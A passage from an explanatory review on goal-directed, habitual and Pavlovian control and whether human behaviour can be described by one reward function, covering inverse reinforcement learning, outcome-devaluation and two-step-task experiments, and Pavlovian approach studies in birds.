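# Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed control, and whether human behaviour expresses one reward function

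## What would it mean for a person to have one reward function?

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually explain human behaviour as the product of several control systems: goal-directed planning, habit, and Pavlovian responses. Pavlovian responses are built-in reactions, such as approach and withdrawal, to cues that predict good or bad events. Economists and computer scientists tend to describe the same behaviour as the pursuit of a single quantity, which economists call utility and computer scientists call reward. Both fields have methods for inferring this quantity from what people do. In computer science, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The two descriptions of behaviour may not be compatible.

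Suppose Ruth leaves work meaning to collect a prescription from a pharmacy a few streets out of her way. At the corner she turns towards home out of habit and walks fifty metres before she notices. She turns back to follow her plan, but as she passes a bakery the smell of bread draws her in, although she ate an hour ago and has resolved to stop buying pastries. When she comes out, the pharmacy has shut. An observer with only a record of her movements might conclude that she values a pastry above her medicine, but Ruth would deny it. She could have been pursuing one set of rewards badly, several sets, or none.

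### Three ways of controlling an action

In goal-directed control, a person chooses an action by predicting its outcome and what that outcome is worth now. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for it. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the person must want that outcome when choosing. Ruth's trip to the pharmacy meets both criteria if she would have cancelled it on hearing that a friend had already picked up the prescription.

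Under habitual control, a situation triggers an action regardless of how much the person currently values its outcome. When Ruth reaches the corner, she turns towards home out of habit, even if she needs to be somewhere else that evening. A popular explanation is model-free learning, an algorithm that stores a running estimate of each action's value without representing the outcome itself, but researchers dispute whether human habits work this way.

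Pavlovian control draws a person towards cues that predict something good and makes them hold back or withdraw from cues that predict something bad, "irrespective of the benefit of that action" (Dolan and Dayan). It relies on learning about events that happen whatever the organism does. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli point out in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* that this learning can prepare an animal for food that is on its way, but cannot teach it how to get the next meal.

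### States, rewards and values

The single-quantity description uses a few terms that economics and computer science share. A state is a situation a person can be in, and an action is something she can do there. A policy is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The value of an action is the total reward she can expect from taking it and from what follows. Most models also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

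Suppose Ruth stands at the corner and can go to either the bakery or the pharmacy. Going to the bakery gives a reward of 4 now and nothing afterwards. Going to the pharmacy gives −1 now, for the walk, and 10 tomorrow, when the medicine works. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the value of the bakery is 4 and the value of the pharmacy is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. An optimal agent maximises expected total discounted reward, so it goes to the pharmacy despite the lower immediate reward.

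If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the pharmacy is worth −1 + 5 = 4, the same as the bakery. Below 0.5, the optimal agent buys the pastry, even though the reward function has not changed. So if Ruth goes to the bakery, she might care little about her health, or she might care a good deal but give tomorrow little weight. Analysts often avoid this problem by assuming a discount factor, according to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of economists' and computer scientists' methods, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

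### From behaviour back to reward

IRL runs the calculation in reverse: it takes the policy, or a sample of behaviour, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for behaviour that is already optimal. They identified the main trouble at once, which is that a large set of reward functions will make any given policy optimal. (A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.)

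Real people also vary. If Ruth were an optimal agent she would go to the pharmacy on every such evening, and a single pastry would refute the model. The usual remedy is a noisy-rational choice rule, which goes by the names Boltzmann, logit and softmax. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

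β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, Ruth picks at random. If the pharmacy has a value of 8 and the alternative a value of 4, she chooses the pharmacy 73% of the time at β = 0.25 and 98% of the time at β = 1. As β grows without limit, her choices approach optimal.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for the exponential rule. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some tolerable average amount. Many probability distributions satisfy that condition. The exponential rule is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about which mistakes she makes. β falls as the tolerated shortfall rises. At β = 0.25, Ruth gives up 4 units of value on 27% of evenings, an average shortfall of about 1.1 units per evening.

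Suppose that over a hundred identical evenings, a person visits the pharmacy 73 times and the bakery 27 times. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, which under the rule equals β times the difference between the two values. The pharmacy could therefore be worth 4 more than the bakery if β is 0.25, or only 1 more if β is 1. An observer can estimate the product of β and the value difference from these choices, but not either one separately.

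Even with β settled, the observer has a difference in value, and different rewards can produce the same difference. Ruth's rewards for going to the pharmacy are −1 for the walk and 10 for the next day, which give a value of 8 after discounting. If they were instead 8 for the walk and 0 for the next day, the value would still be 8 and her policy would be the same. The two reward functions predict different behaviour only when the world changes. If the pharmacy runs out of the drug, going there is worth −1 under the original rewards, so she goes to the bakery, which is worth 4. Under the replacement rewards, going to the pharmacy is still worth 8, so she goes there even though it has no drug. Rawat and Rust give the general result. If each state is assigned any number h, then adding the discounted h of the next state to the reward and subtracting the h of the present state leaves behaviour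 unchanged in the original environment, but not necessarily in a new one.

The replacement rewards turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes this as a practical danger for machines that learn rewards from human choices. People choose a car partly for how well it will age, so their choices reflect value as well as reward, and standard learning methods can mistake value for reward.

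The noise in Ruth's choices can be interpreted in three ways, all of which produce the same formula. In the economists' models, she always takes the option that is best for her, and her choices look random because her preferences shift from evening to evening in ways the observer cannot see. In the IRL literature, Rawat and Rust explain, the randomness comes from a direct preference for mixing one's actions, which they find hard to justify for a human being. Researchers who call β a rationality parameter treat departures from the best option as errors. The difference matters for Ruth because the economists' interpretation makes her 27 pastry purchases the right choices on those evenings, while the third interpretation makes them mistakes.

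Neither account fits the evening described above very well. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people depart from optimal choice systematically, while the rule allows only for noise that shrinks as the stakes grow. Ruth takes the wrong turn at the same corner every time, and the smell of bread always pulls in the same direction.

### Four things called reward

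The much-quoted "reward hypothesis" in reinforcement learning holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether that is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. It depends just as much on what one means by reward. *Cultural Incentive Learning* criticises the inconsistent use of words like goal, value, reward and utility, both across disciplines and between rival theories within a single discipline. To answer the question about Ruth, we need to separate four meanings.

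The plainest sense of "reward" is an outcome in the world, such as the pastry, the medicine or the drop of juice that an experimenter gives a monkey. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, uses the word this way, describing rewards as objects that induce learning, approach, choices and emotions. But *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* points out that the environment supplies no evaluation, even of food. Evolution has presumably built internal mechanisms to evaluate outcomes, for instance by registering whether the body has moved closer to a healthy set point. In this sense, Ruth has one reward function if her planning, habits and Pavlovian reactions all value the same things in the same proportions.

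Neuroscientists also use "reward" for a teaching signal in the brain. Brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons encode a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward expected, and the brain learns by using this difference to correct its next prediction. O'Doherty and colleagues describe the signal as closely resembling one in reinforcement-learning algorithms. Because it measures surprise, a pastry exactly as good as Ruth expected produces no error, however much she enjoys it. In this sense, "one reward function" would mean that one internal quantity trains all the systems, which is a hypothesis about anatomy and computation. However, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the brain's reward function changes with life stage and social context, so we cannot assume a single static function even for one person.

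A reward function can also mean any function that reproduces a person's behaviour, which is what IRL produces. Almost everybody has one in this sense, because we can set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Ruth at the corner, this gives −0.31 for the pharmacy and −1.31 for the bakery. With β = 1, the exponentials of these numbers are 0.73 and 0.27, the frequencies that the observer started from. Future states don't change the result, because every state has a value of zero under these rewards. Rawat and Rust use this "trivial estimator" as a warning. The same construction works for a person whose habits and plans conflict, and for a person who decides everything by tossing a coin, provided that the states include whatever the behaviour depends on. The claim that a person has one reward function therefore has content only if we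 require more of the function, for example that it be simple, or that it predict what Ruth will do when the bakery moves.

Last, reward can stand for what the person cares about. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, uses it in roughly this sense when he gives a chocolate bar a value of 10 and the fridge that holds it a value of 0. In his example, the fridge is useful, but nobody wants it for its own sake. A function fitted to behaviour can fail to capture what a person cares about. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. IRL would assign a high reward to radios that are on, yet it seems wrong to say that the man wants them on. Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, discusses the case as an objection to equating desire with a disposition to act.

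Some philosophers think that caring is a state of the brain's teaching system, but they disagree about which state. Pober's example is a man who remembers loving a certain chocolate bar as a child, buys one with his mouth watering, and finds it much too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with what the system registers as rewarding on receipt, which implies that he did not want the bar. Pober identifies them with what the system predicts will be rewarding, which implies that he wanted it and was disappointed. De Font Reaulx proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable. Other evidence can then count too, so someone who wants a doughnut can want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without taking a bite. He also describes a man who optimises for holiness. We could explain this man's psychology even if holiness did not exist, so what a person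 cares about need not be an outcome that can actually occur.

The same caution applies to artificial agents. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward during training reinforces some of an agent's computations over others, and that the trained agent need not value the reward itself.

If "one reward function" refers to what Ruth cares about, it means that her ends fit on one scale and that her plans, habits and impulses serve them with varying success. This is the strongest of the four claims and the closest to the hypothesis that a hidden utility function underlies all the systems. It is also the hardest to check, because an impossibility theorem shows that we cannot separate a person's values from the way they decide by observing behaviour alone.

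### Why economists and AI designers need an answer

Both groups fit a function to behaviour and use it as a guide to what people care about. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. "Better off" is measured by the fitted preferences, so if habit or showroom impulse shaped the purchases, it also shaped the welfare figures. Designers of AI systems face the same problem at a larger scale. Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110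 million trips, and its recommendations improved their measure of route quality by 16–24%. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns from the comparisons. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard version applies the exponential rule with one fixed β to all the feedback. It therefore treats a considered judgement and a reflex as equally good evidence of what the person wants.

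## How do goal-directed and habitual control work, and when do they disagree?

Planning and habit lead to the same action most of the time. Someone who turns left out of the office every evening to go home would usually turn left after thinking about it too. To find out which system controls an action, experimenters have to change something that immediately affects one system but not the other. The easiest thing to change is how much the person wants the outcome.

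Suppose a man regularly uses two vending machines. Machine A gives chocolate, worth 10 to him, and machine B gives water, worth 4, so he prefers A. One afternoon he eats so many of a colleague's chocolates that another piece would be worth only 1. Which machine he uses next depends on how he works out the value of using each one.

### Searching a model

A planner needs a model of the world. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide this model into transitions (where each action leads), outcomes (what is there) and utilities (how desirable each outcome is now). To evaluate machine A, the planner follows the transition from pressing the button to receiving chocolate, then looks up what chocolate is currently worth. After the box arrives, A's value falls from 10 to 1 while B's stays at 4, so the man switches to B on his next press. He has never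 used A while full, but he can work out its new value by combining two facts he learned separately, that A gives chocolate and that he has had enough of it.

Reinforcement learning usually merges outcomes and utilities into a single reward function. That still works here if the state includes how hungry the man is, because the function can then assign chocolate a reward of 10 when he is hungry and 1 when he is not.

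The drawback of planning is that it requires searching through possible paths, and there can be many. A task with ten steps and two options at each has 1,024 paths to compare. A planner can ignore most branches, which is called pruning, but it may then miss a reward or hazard on a branch it never explored.

### Updating a stored value

Model-free learning avoids the search by relying on stored values. After every action, the learner corrects the stored value by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the term in brackets below. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets that fraction:

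new stored value = old stored value + learning rate × (reward received − old stored value)

The stored value of A is 10. The box of chocolates doesn't change it, because the man did not press A to get them and the number contains no information about chocolate. So he presses A and receives a piece worth 1. The prediction error is 1 − 10 = −9. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value falls by 1.8 to 8.2, which is still above B's value of 4, so he presses A again. Further presses bring it to 6.76, 5.61, 4.69 and 3.95. A's stored value falls below B's only after the fifth press, and by then he has collected five rewards of 1 instead of five rewards of 4. A learning rate of 0.5 would have needed only two presses, but it would also make the stored values change sharply after every lucky or unlucky outcome.

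When a reward comes at the end of a sequence, the learner passes the reward's value back to earlier actions by treating the stored value of the next action as part of the reward for the present one. For example, a rat might have to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet worth 1. All stored values start at 0, and the learning rate is again 0.2. After the first pellet, the stored value is 0.2 for entering the tray and still 0 for pressing the lever. These values rise to 0.36 and 0.04 after the second pellet, and to 0.49 and 0.10 after the third. A planner can trace a path from the lever to the food after seeing the sequence work once.

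The two methods therefore disagree when a person has learned about a change but has not yet acted and experienced its results. The change can be in which outcome each action leads to, or in how much the outcome is worth. If the man watches an engineer swap the contents of the machines, he will go straight to B for chocolate if he plans, but his stored values will still favour A.

One intermediate design, the successor representation, stores which outcomes an action eventually leads to, but not what they are worth. It adapts immediately when chocolate loses its appeal, but not when someone rearranges the route to it. An animal that adapts in an experiment when an outcome's worth changes is therefore not necessarily searching a full model.

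### Devaluing a rat's food

The two algorithms resemble two older theories of animal learning. Edward Tolman held that animals learn which outcome an action produces, while Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and an action. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, Tolman's theory predicts that a rat will press a lever less if it stops wanting the food, or if pressing stops producing it. On Thorndike's theory, neither change should affect how much the rat presses until further experience weakens the link.

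*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test of outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take the rats away from the lever and devalue the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by following the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally the rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. If it still produced pellets, a rat could taste an unwanted one after its first press and correct a stored value, as the man does at machine A. The lack of pellets also discourages pressing, so the experimenters compare these rats with others that get no pellets during the test either, but whose pellets were not devalued.

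After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food. This is the main evidence that repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits, but repetition isn't the only factor. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The action closest to the food apparently remains sensitive too, since an overtrained rat may keep pressing the lever for unwanted pellets but be slower to enter the tray to collect them. The evidence for this result is weaker, because in one of the main experiments the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

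Lesions in different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine signal, can disrupt one kind of control and spare the other. In a lecture on work by Yin and colleagues, Daw explains that rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum (towards the top and outer side) learn to press normally but never form the habit. However long they train, they stop pressing when the food loses its value. Rats with lesions in the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum behave habitually even after brief training.

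Two regions of the rat's prefrontal cortex show a similar contrast. Dolan and Dayan report that, after either limited or extended training, rats with prelimbic lesions are insensitive to devaluation, while rats with infralimbic lesions are sensitive to it. The infralimbic result fits poorly with a simple map that puts planning in the prefrontal cortex and habit in the striatum, because it shows that habits also depend on part of the prefrontal cortex. The lesions also show that either kind of control can guide behaviour when the other is disabled, even at stages of training when the other would normally dominate.

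### Control by the less uncertain system

A theory of the two systems has to explain why control passes to habit with training, and why this happens for some actions and not others. The best-known proposal is in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). Under this proposal, each system estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, as opposed to risk. A bet that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads is risky, but a person who knows the odds is certain that it is worth £5 on average.

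The goal-directed and habitual systems both start with uncertain estimates of how valuable each action is. Uncertainty falls faster in the goal-directed system, because each observation improves its model and so improves its estimates for every action that leads to the same place. The habitual system's stored values take longer to learn, because information about a reward passes back one action at a time. More training reduces the uncertainty in both systems but never removes it, because the world may have changed and old evidence gradually becomes less relevant.

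Daw and colleagues assume that search is noisy and that each further step adds more noise, whereas looking up a stored value adds almost none. Without this assumption, the planner would always control behaviour. The lever is two steps from the food, so after enough training the planner's estimates are less certain than the habit system's, and pressing becomes habitual. The tray is only one step away, so the planner's estimates remain more certain and it stays in control. In the experiments with two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each. This reduces the certainty of the stored values most, because they need more data, so the planner stays in control. Simulations of the model reproduced all of these patterns.

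The theory can also explain why rats sometimes keep pressing for a devalued food until they have tasted it in their new condition, for example while full. In experiments by Balleine, the same rats reduced their visits to the food tray immediately but reduced their lever presses only after such a taste. The usual explanation is that the planner has to learn the food's new utility from the taste. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the planner's estimate of the food's value falls at once but becomes less certain, because the rat has never eaten that food while full. The habit system stores its uncertainty along with its values, so devaluation doesn't make those values less certain. Habit therefore controls lever pressing until a taste of the food makes the planner's estimate more certain. If the habit system is disabled, the uncertainty theory predicts that the rat will stop pressing without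 tasting the food, while the usual explanation predicts that it will still need the taste.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that search is noisy. Daw and colleagues point out that search might instead take time or energy, which could also favour habit for actions far from the reward. They also concede that an older theory better explains the effect of reward schedules. Rats form habits more readily when a reward becomes available after an interval than when it depends on the number of presses, and uncertainty doesn't obviously explain why.

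### Trying to give people habits

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to repeat the rat results in people, although early results were promising. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, M&Ms and Fritos, when particular patterns appeared on a screen. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to the keys without receiving any more food. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were sick of, while the three-day group's pressing was less affected. Brain scans of the three-day group showed growing activity in the posterior putamen, roughly the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum.

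De Wit and colleagues then reported five attempts between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by overtraining. In the first two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise, and the experimenters devalued one response by disconnecting an electrode or removing an earpiece. The third used coins with abstract symbols, and some of the coins lost their value in a "stock market crash". The last two repeated the snack experiment, with salty popcorn replacing the Fritos in Amsterdam.

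| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Did longer training reduce sensitivity to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | No clear effect; Bayes factor 1.77 against |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | Inconclusive (p = 0.062), with no steady trend |
| Collecting coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | No; Bayes factor 4.04 against |
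| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average | No; Bayes factor 3.96 against |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 16 blocks | 96 blocks | No |

A Bayes factor of 4 against an effect means the data are four times as likely if training length makes no difference as if it does. That is moderate evidence, and the shock experiment alone provides hardly any. But the participants were plainly not acting out of habit. In the shock experiment, they responded 74% less on average to the harmless cue, but only 2% less to the cue that still warned of a shock. In New York, the three-day group reduced its pressing for the unwanted snack slightly more than the one-day group did.

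Too little repetition is unlikely to be the whole problem. The New York participants pressed 8,642 times, more than Ruth would turn the same corner if she did so every working day for thirty years. But people may pay more attention to their actions in a laboratory than on an ordinary walk home. Watching an experimenter unplug an electrode gives them a strong hint about what to do next, and de Wit and colleagues suspected that such explicit devaluation prompts people to plan.

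The results also affect how psychiatrists interpret the test. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes. Many researchers have taken this as a sign of strong habits, but weak planning would produce the same score, because the test measures only the balance between the two systems. If a large increase in training barely changes the score, weak planning becomes the more likely explanation.

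Later attempts have had more success by making the training less like a test. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people with a phone game, and their insensitivity to devaluation increased with the length of training. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, published in 2025, produced inflexible responding within a session of about an hour. However, it excluded about half of the participants from its first experiment and about 30% from its second, and nobody has yet shown that the inflexibility it measures predicts habits in everyday life. Researchers can now produce something like a habit in people, but only with new and fairly specialised methods.

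### The two-step task

Devaluation gives the experimenter one chance to see the systems disagree. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the systems can disagree repeatedly.

On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, called left and right here. The left symbol leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time. For the right symbol, the percentages are reversed. Each screen offers a choice between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. The 70% and 30% stay fixed, but the chances of a payout drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

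Now suppose someone chooses left, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner is more likely to choose left again, because left ended in a reward. A planner is more likely to choose right, because the win raises the estimated value of the blue screen and right leads there more often. If that estimate rises by 0.1, the value of left rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the value of right by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

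| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely to repeat the first choice | More likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch |
| Usual screen, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat |

A model-free learner is more likely to repeat a choice after a win, whichever screen the win came from, which shows up as a main effect of winning. A planner also takes into account whether the choice usually leads to that screen. If it doesn't, a win makes the planner less likely to repeat the choice, which shows up as an interaction between winning and the type of screen. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found both effects. The effect of winning was clearly positive in 14 people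 and the interaction in 10, with 7 people showing both.

They then fitted a hybrid model, which calculates both kinds of value and takes a weighted average:

net value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

Here w is the weight on planning. Its median was 0.39, which leaves 0.61 for the model-free values. If the man at the vending machines used these weights just after finishing the chocolates, machine A would have a net value of 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 10 = 6.49. He would press A three times before its net value fell below 4, compared with no presses for a pure planner and five for a pure model-free learner. This blend differs from the uncertainty theory's winner-takes-all rule, though that theory's creators mentioned weighting by uncertainty as a natural extension.

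Brain scans suggest that the two systems may not be entirely separate. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, also reflected planned values, and did so more strongly in people whose choices depended more on planning. Researchers had previously attributed prediction errors in this region to a model-free learner.

### Planners with the wrong model

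The two-step task became the standard way to measure how much people plan, but the measure relies on planners understanding the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt that they did while studying something else. In an essay on how the work began, they describe setting out to study habits and unexpectedly finding that some rewards made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither system could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the instructions, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave physical reasons for what happened, an idea they took from a children's version of the task. With the new instructions, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

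Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, reported preliminary results from two versions of the task. Twenty-one people played a version with magic carpets and 24 played one with spaceships, with the same probabilities as the original task. The median weight on planning was 0.76 for the carpets and 0.79 for the spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people.

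They also simulated agents that only planned but misunderstood the task. One type treated a particular first symbol as unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed it. Another learned faster from the usual screens (learning rate 0.8) than from the unusual ones (0.2), as a person might if they thought the unusual screens were flukes. The standard analysis classified both types as partly model-free.

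A simplified calculation for the second type shows how this happens. Give each screen a starting value of 0.5 and each win a value of 1. A win on the usual screen raises that screen's value by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chosen symbol leads there 70% of the time and the other symbol 30%, so the chosen symbol gains 0.28 and the other gains 0.12, an advantage of 0.16. A win on the unusual screen raises that screen's value by only 0.1, which gives the chosen symbol a disadvantage of 0.04. Averaged over the two cases, repeating a choice that won has an advantage of 0.06. The agent therefore shows the plain effect of winning that supposedly reveals model-free learning, even though it has stored no value for either first symbol.

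*Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners*, the full study by Feher da Silva and Hare, adds evidence that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways. Standard analyses may also make the opposite error, counting a model-free learner as a planner, if the learner picks up correlations between where rewards have recently appeared and which first choice is good.

### Replies and newer evidence

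The most direct reply, *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022), tested people on a simplified task without first telling them how it worked. The first choice led to its usual screen position 80% of the time. There were four sessions of 300 trials each. In the first session, the choices of 67 healthy volunteers showed a strong effect of winning and no significant interaction, as a model-free learner's would. By the third, only 10 of the 67 were measurably planning. The researchers then explained the task to some of the volunteers, and planning increased sharply in the fourth session.

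They also tested the muddled-planner explanation. Three planners with incorrect beliefs fitted the uninstructed volunteers' choices worse than any of the standard models did. That counts against those three beliefs, but people can misunderstand a task in many other ways. The volunteers' response times are more telling. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key in about 399 milliseconds after a usual transition and 514 after an unusual one. They were already prepared for the likelier result, even though they didn't take it into account when choosing. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) likewise found signs in mouse movements that people knew the structure of a task without using it to choose. If so, a person can have a model and still not plan with it, which is hard to explain as simple misunderstanding.

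Both sides agree that explaining the task makes people plan more, but they disagree about what people were doing before the explanation. Feher da Silva and Hare's participants could easily form a mistaken theory from their instructions, whereas the volunteers in the reply had almost nothing to form a theory from. Quite possibly, the first group were mostly confused planners and the second mostly model-free learners. Either way, a weight such as 0.39 describes a person given a particular set of instructions, and we should not treat it as a fixed measure of how much that person plans.

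Newer studies still find mixtures of goal-directed and habitual control. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), a study of alcohol use disorder, the mean weight on planning was 0.63, and both the effect of winning and the interaction were significant. The researchers checked that their method could recover the weights of simulated hybrids, so the weights are meaningful if people are hybrids. But the same analysis would also assign a weight to a muddled planner.

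A task with no unusual screens avoids some of the confusion. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) showed 140 students one of two pairs of spaceships on each trial. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. A planner who finds treasure on the red planet with one pair will also choose the red-bound ship in the other pair, but a model-free learner won't, because it has learned only that the ship it took was a good choice. For the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80% of the time, so repeating a successful choice usually worked. The other group saw the pair change 80% of the time, which made planning more useful. In a second, identical phase for both groups, those who had seen more changes planned more. The difference was modest, at 0.4 standard deviations, but it suggests that people learn how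 much planning is worthwhile in a given situation.

Held and colleagues interpret this as people weighing the benefits of planning against the extra effort it requires. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023) challenges the assumption that planning takes more effort. It found that instructions which led people to plan more correctly also reduced their mental effort. It also identified flaws in earlier analyses of the ventral striatum, and a corrected analysis found no model-free prediction errors there. People might still plan more when planning brings greater rewards, as the spaceship experiment indicates, but not necessarily because habit is the less effortful default.

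*Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* (2026) studies the question in mazes and adds a more demanding test. After fitting each model to a person's moves, the researchers used it to generate a route to the target, without correcting it along the way with the person's actual moves. This can reveal a model that fits individual choices well but could not have produced the whole route.

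Using the two-step task to study habits raises another problem. If habits come from model-free learning, people who look model-free on a learning task should be more likely to keep working for devalued outcomes. In an exploratory analysis, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* found instead that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour after devaluation, while model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. The two tests may measure different things. Some researchers go further and argue that habits involve no stored values, only links between situations and actions that grow stronger with repetition.

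## How do Pavlovian responses change what people do?

Planning and habit both depend on what an action has led to in the past, whereas Pavlovian responses to cues are built in. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour (2009) attribute them to evolution and point out that they can help, harm or make no difference. These responses are hard to spot in ordinary life because the built-in response to food, walking towards it, is usually also a good way to get it. Experimenters therefore create situations in which the built-in response is the wrong one.

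### Responses that earn nothing

If a light regularly comes on before food arrives, pigeons start to peck at the light, although the food would come anyway. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* that pigeons carry on pecking even when the experimenter withholds the food every time they peck. An animal guided by the consequences of its actions would stop pecking.

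To test whether pigeons might have learned to peck earlier in life, when pecking got them fed, Woodruff and Starr (1978) raised chicks without that experience. In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, they force-fed the chicks from hatching, so the chicks never approached or touched food or water for themselves. The chicks still approached a lit key that predicted food or water and directed their species' feeding or drinking movements at it, but they did not do this when the key predicted sand. Reward could not have taught them the response, because they had never had a chance to earn anything by it.

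### Chasing food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so every centimetre they walked towards it widened the gap by a centimetre. A chick 7.6 cm from the cup could reach it only by walking 7.6 cm away from it, while the cup travelled 15.2 cm and caught up. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial.

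Within each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move and half saw their whole surroundings move with it. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, those that saw only the cup move succeeded 35% of the time and the others 22%. When it moved half as far, the rates were 99% and 94%. The unsuccessful chicks were motivated, since some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. Once Hershberger turned the machinery off, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time.

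One chick in the hardest condition got around the problem by sidestepping along the runway with its head up, watching a piece of glittery tape above the cup instead of the cup. It lowered its head when the tape was directly in front of it, and failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head too soon or too late, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did.

Researchers often cite this experiment as a classic case of Pavlovian control, but Hershberger explained it differently. He thought that a chick aims to make the image of the cup grow larger, and that a feedback loop automatically moves its legs until this happens. When the experimenter reverses how walking changes what the chick sees, the loop increases the error it normally corrects. On this view, the chick is pursuing a goal but cannot change how it steers. The experiment does not show which explanation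 is right. The pigeons are a clearer example of Pavlovian control because they steer accurately, and their pecks land on the light even though pecking it loses them the food.

### Pressing and holding back

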